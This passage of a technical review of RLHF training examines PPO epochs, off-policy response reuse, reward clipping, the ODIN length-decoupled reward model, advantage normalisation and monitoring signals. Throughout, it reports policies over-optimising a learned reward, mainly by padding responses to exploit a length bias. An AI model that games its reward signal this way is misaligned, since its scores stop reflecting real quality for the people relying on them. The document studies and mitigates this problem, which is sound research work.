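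Quality was measured by how often the gold model scored the policy's summary above the human-written one. The starting model won about 25% of these comparisons. PPO did best when every update used fresh responses. Two minibatches per batch gave similar results, and more minibatches made learning progressively slower. But all the runs followed the same general curve when win rate was plotted against KL.

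This is evidence that a lagging penalty does not greatly worsen the trade-off. If the code stored the penalty at sampling, as PPO code normally does, the last update on each of the largest batches used a penalty 63 updates old.

However, the policies trained on the oldest responses may not have changed enough to over-optimise. With 64 minibatches, only online DPO, a different training method, learned a reasonable amount. A PPO policy that barely changes will stay near the start of almost any curve. The runs were also short, as Huang and colleagues trained on a million responses for the same task, nearly eight times as many.

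Noukhovitch and colleagues also measured KL only approximately, using the starting model's perplexity on the policy's summaries. This perplexity reflects the KL plus the policy's entropy, so if a policy becomes more repetitive, the fall in its entropy can hide part of a rise in KL.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with PPO on responses generated by the previous version of the policy. GPT-4o preferred its answers to human-written ones 52.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for a policy trained on responses from the current version. The two policies also had similar KL and proxy rewards, so this small delay made little difference.

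### Two or three updates on the same responses

In the same paper, Noukhovitch and colleagues ran the test closest to repeated PPO epochs. They sampled one minibatch at a time and made one, two or three updates on it, using models with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, more updates gave a higher gold win rate for the same number of responses. At all three sizes, more updates also led to a higher KL at the same win rate.

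This test may not have used PPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the repeated updates "ppo epochs" but don't name the loss. They ran the test in their asynchronous summarisation setup, which they describe elsewhere as using online DPO, so the test probably used online DPO.

Online DPO samples two responses to each prompt and uses the reward model to decide which is better. It then minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(y₊) / π_ref(y₊) ] − β log[ π(y₋) / π_ref(y₋) ] )

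where y₊ is the response with the higher score and y₋ the other. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with their relative probability under the reference model.

Unlike PPO's loss, this one uses no critic or stored advantages. It uses only the order of the two scores, so a very large scoring error has no more effect than a small one that reverses the same pair. The code recalculates the comparison with the reference model at every update, so a lagging KL penalty can't explain the extra drift. Repeating the same ranking mistakes could explain it, and PPO would have a similar problem. PPO's ratio clipping might limit the effect, but its stored KL penalty might make it worse.

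Extra updates per step also made the responses older, because asynchronous training used responses from the previous step. The responses were one update old with one update per step, but with three, they were three updates old at the first update and five at the last. The PPO runs suggest that such a small delay would have little effect on the curve, but that result may not apply to online DPO.

Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that extra updates worsened the trade-off between win rate and KL. However, they compare the final points of the runs, and by then the runs with three updates per minibatch had made three times as many updates in total. If the win rate had nearly stopped rising, those runs could have reached a similar win rate at a higher KL by moving further along the same curve of win rate against KL. Measurements throughout each run would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

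Even so, the result is a reason not to judge reuse only by how many responses it saves. The extra updates raised the smaller models' win rates for a given number of responses, but a developer with a limit on KL might have reached a higher win rate with fresh responses.

### Recent studies of updates per batch

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of PPO epochs and measured the result with a gold reward. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) comes close to doing the first, with 74 runs that varied the number of updates per batch. Of the 29 runs with more than one update, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 with a single update. The update count combines minibatches and epochs, and the runs also differed in their starting policies, response limits and rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeated epochs.

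The study also assessed only whether the optimisation stayed stable. In some runs that it counted as stable, accuracy peaked and then declined.

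## What happens when clipping and batch reuse are combined

Most experiments change either the reward or the number of updates per batch and keep the other fixed. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) varied both in a large sweep, but its results come from a small model of that period.

### The ODIN sweep

Chen and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked, and then ran PPO with combinations of these settings:

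- reward clipping at ±2, at ±4 or not at all
- rollout batches of 32, 64 or 256 responses, always with minibatches of 32
- ratio clipping with ε at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4
- four KL coefficients from 0.0025 to 0.02
- three learning rates

The sweep covered 324 combinations of settings, though some runs with the lowest KL coefficient were not finished. The paper's appendix lists one PPO epoch for every run, so the sweep varied the number of minibatches per rollout batch, from one to eight, and did not test repeated training on the same responses.

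Chen and colleagues used response length as their measure of over-optimisation, because the reward model favoured long answers. GPT-4, their judge, also tends to favour them, so they compared policies of similar length. The judge compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's own, which averaged 220 tokens, and they calculated

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts

For each setting, they plotted the best win score any checkpoint reached at each length. A setting helped if it raised this curve.

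| Setting | Without reward clipping | With reward clipping in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Higher KL coefficient | Shorter responses, lower win score | Little effect near the starting length |
| Tighter ratio clipping | About 2.5 points better | No clear trend: 0.1 and 0.4 both beat 0.2 |
| Larger rollout batch | No benefit | No benefit, and longer responses |

A well-chosen reward limit gave a higher win score than no clipping at response lengths near Vicuna's, but finding it took tuning. Chen and colleagues also tested reward clipping in ReMax, a method without a critic. A suitable limit helped there too, but a limit of 1 hindered learning. This may be because ReMax subtracts the score of the policy's most likely response from the score of a sampled one, and a low limit can remove the difference. If the most likely response scores 1.5 and the sampled one scores 3, the sampled response has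 an advantage of 1.5, but clipping both scores at 1 leaves no difference except in the KL penalty.

The differences between PPO settings are small for a test of this size. A gain of 2.5 points is a net change of seven or eight prompts out of 300, and the standard error of one checkpoint's win score can reach 5.8 points. Taking the best checkpoint from each group also favours groups with more runs. The results with reward clipping seem to pool all three clipping choices, so some of their improvement over the unclipped results could be luck. The direct comparison of ±2, ±4 and no clipping is fairer because each had about the same number of runs.

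### Why older responses did not help

With minibatches of 32, rollout batches of 32, 64 and 256 made 0%, 50% and 87.5% of the responses off-policy, respectively. Policies trained on more off-policy data tended to write longer responses, and their best win scores at lengths near Vicuna's were lower. Chen and colleagues had expected older responses to reduce over-optimisation, because an earlier version of the policy would have learned fewer ways to exploit the reward.

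Outdated predictions from the critic may not explain the lower scores. In the paper's pseudo-code, the critic makes new predictions for every minibatch, much as in the fix that stabilised Ivison and colleagues' runs. The lower scores could also come partly from how the policies were compared. If most policies trained on large batches wrote long responses, few of their checkpoints would be near 220 tokens, and the best of a few checkpoints is usually worse than the best of many. Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against KL instead of length and found about the same curve for PPO at every data age they tested.

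*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) seems to contradict the ODIN result. It reports training on a fixed set of responses to maths problems with checkable answers. Average accuracy was 44.2% with batches of 32 and 41.9% with batches of 256. But the smaller batches also allowed more updates (1,259 in total), while Chen and colleagues made 702 updates in every run. When the maths experiments also fixed the number of updates, occasional fresh responses were still important.

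### Repeated passes and the ratio limit

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, making up to 16 passes over each batch of responses with one update per pass. Training became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations, while the share of tokens with clipped ratios rose.

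They also replaced ratio clipping with a penalty that grows as a token's probability ratio ρ moves away from 1:

ρA − (|A| / 2ε)(ρ − 1)²

With an advantage of 1 and ε at 0.2, this objective peaks at 1.1 when the ratio is 1.2 and falls to 0.875 when the ratio is 1.5. When the ratio is above 1.2, an update therefore lowers the token's probability, whereas the ordinary clipped objective is flat there. The penalty kept training stable for more passes.

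The penalty also reduced the policy's use of length to raise a learned reward. In RLHF runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ordinary clipped objective and the penalty had similar raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 18.2% and 17.1%. After adjustment for length, the penalty's win rate was higher, at 11.3% compared with 7.3%. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that tighter ratio clipping helped when rewards were unclipped. Neither experiment tested whether a tighter limit makes repeated passes safe with a clipped reward.

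### Old responses in the bounded-reward experiments

Fu and colleagues combined bounded rewards with old data in all their PPO runs. Their code kept four earlier batches in a buffer. At each step it trained on one of them, chosen at random, and replaced it with the newest batch. A batch therefore waited four updates on average, and about 10% of batches waited more than eight. The centred sigmoid still prevented most of the over-optimisation.

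Bounding the reward also helped without the buffer. Fu and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with A2C, a related method with a critic but no ratio clipping, using only new responses. With raw scores, the model over-optimised and then collapsed, and its win rate fell to 40%, whereas it stayed near 74% with the sigmoid. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without reusing old data. The A2C runs used half the learning rate of the PPO runs, so comparing the two does not show how much harm the buffer did.

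### Repairing the reward model instead

Chen and colleagues could not find a simple rule for tuning all these settings together, so they changed the reward model. Earlier work had also suggested that the reward model was the source of the problem. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried several changes to PPO, including reward scaling and a stronger KL penalty. These often limited the growth in response length, but responses always remained longer than the supervised model's. On one question-answering dataset, only 2% of standard PPO's gain in reward came from anything other than length.

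The ODIN reward model has two outputs, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Training uses their sum to predict which response people preferred, and adds this term to the loss:

| corr(r_Q, length) | − corr(r_L, length)

Minimising this loss term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation with length towards 1. A further term keeps the weights of the two outputs from overlapping. PPO then uses only the quality score.

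| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the preferred response was longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the preferred response was shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

At lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on the quality score beat the best PPO policies from the ordinary reward model, even though those baselines came from a larger search that included reward clipping and length penalties. Eight students also preferred the ODIN policies to length-penalised ones of similar length. However, when the better response was shorter, the reward model still scored the worse one higher more than half the time.

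The repair failed when Fu and colleagues later trained a policy on an ODIN quality score until over-optimisation was severe. The policy's length-adjusted win rate was 0%, and its responses were about four times as long as the supervised model's, the longest of any method they compared. Removing the correlation with length in the training comparisons does not guarantee accurate scores for responses very different from those in the comparisons. A policy can also exploit other errors and produce long text as a side effect.

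### When most of a batch reaches the cap

In the earlier example, clipping one extreme score of 50 made the differences between ordinary responses easier to learn from, but clipping can make those differences harder to learn from if most scores reach the cap.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, with a cap of 5. Seven reach the cap and the other scores 4.9. The mean is 4.9875 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

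- about +0.38 for each of the seven capped responses
- about −2.65 for the response that scored 4.9

These advantages would be the same if the last response had scored −5. Normalising removes the size of the gap, so a slightly worse response has the same effect as a very bad one.

The cap can even change the sign of an advantage. If the seven capped responses originally scored 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5, normalising the raw scores would have given the 5.5 response an advantage of −1.06, but after clipping it gets +0.38.

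Each additional epoch again pushes down the probability of the response that scored 4.9. If each epoch lowered the probability of every token in a 200-token response by 1%, the whole response would be 13% as likely after one epoch as it was originally, and only 0.03% as likely after four. Ratio clipping would not prevent this, because each token's ratio would still be about 0.96.

If all eight responses reach the cap, only the KL penalty still affects the update. If the penalty is in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, the advantages are zero and the penalty keeps its normal strength. If it is in the reward, as is usual in PPO, normalising magnifies the differences in penalty between responses. With a coefficient of 0.05 and log-ratios between 10 and 12, the penalties differ by at most 0.1, but after normalising they produce advantages of ordinary size. The update then pulls the policy towards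 the reference model much more strongly than is normal for that coefficient.

The example matches how GRPO normalises within a group. PPO normalises over a larger batch, so the problem appears only when most of that batch is at the cap and the critic has learned to predict scores near it. A moving interval would avoid the ties, but it wouldn't limit how high scores can rise.

Several experiments support the part of this argument about normalising. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a Llama model with GRPO on a learned reward. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. The paper's explanation is that when true differences in quality are small, most of the variation in scores is noise, which the division magnifies. The same change made little difference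 on maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster learning and higher peak rewards without the division.

In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw the problem even with right-or-wrong rewards when the maths questions were easy. Rewards became nearly identical, so dividing by their small standard deviation inflated the advantages and destabilised training. They recommend subtracting each group's mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch's standard deviation were 1.5 in the example, the advantages would be about +0.01 and −0.06. This would help less as more of the batch reached the cap. None of these experiments clipped a learned reward, so the effect of a saturated cap over several epochs is still a prediction.

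### What to monitor

**The share of scores at the cap** gives an early warning of this problem. If half of all responses reach the cap, independently of one another, only 3.5% of groups of eight have seven or more responses there. If 90% reach it, 81% of groups do. Scores for the same prompt tend to be similar, so real groups can have this many responses at the cap even when the overall share is lower.

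In training on checkable answers, *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes a harmful collapse, in which all the responses in a group start getting the same reward early on, from a successful run that has levelled off, in which rewards still vary within groups. Clipping alone can also make the rewards in a group identical, so it helps to log the raw scores alongside the clipped ones. If the raw scores still vary while the clipped ones do not, the cap is the cause.

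The share of tokens with clipped ratios is most useful when reported separately for each update in a batch, because an average can hide a sharp rise in the last epoch. No single level is normal. Liu and colleagues measured about 0.3% for models without instruction training, well below the 5% ceiling reported in *Back to Basics*. According to *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025), a gradual rise early in training is expected, but a persistently high share without meaningful changes to the policy suggests that training is stuck.

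Tracking how far the policy moves takes two KL measurements. The KL between the current policy and the version that sampled the batch measures how far the repeated updates have moved it. The KL from the reference model measures the total drift, which can't be calculated from the per-batch values alone. KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so 100 batches that each move the policy by a KL of 0.01 would give a total of about 1 if the changes pointed in unrelated directions, but about 100 if they all pointed the same way.

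*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run in which the average internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds of training, while scores on outside tests collapsed in the later rounds. KL was a poor signal for when to stop because it measured drift from the previous round's policy rather than from the original model.

The win rate from an independent judge is still the only direct test of quality. The judge should not share the reward model's training data, and the comparison should account for response length. It also helps to check some of the judge's decisions against human judgments. On 200 pairs from Fu and colleagues, GPT-5-nano's choices matched those of each of two human annotators about 75% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 78% of the time.

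Together, the measurements can suggest which setting to change. The suggestions below follow from the mechanisms above, and no experiment has tested them as a set.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most scores at the cap, raw scores still varied, win rate flat | The cap hides most differences between responses | Stop, or raise the cap if the judge confirms that higher scores mean better responses |
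| Clipped-ratio share and within-batch KL rise sharply in later epochs | Too much movement on each batch | Fewer epochs or a lower learning rate |
| Few scores at the cap, KL from the reference model rising, win rate falling | The policy exploits errors below the cap | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then lower the cap or repair the reward model |
| Most scores at the cap, win rate falling | Capped responses include bad ones, or normalising magnifies trivial differences | Read the capped responses, and stop dividing by the standard deviation |
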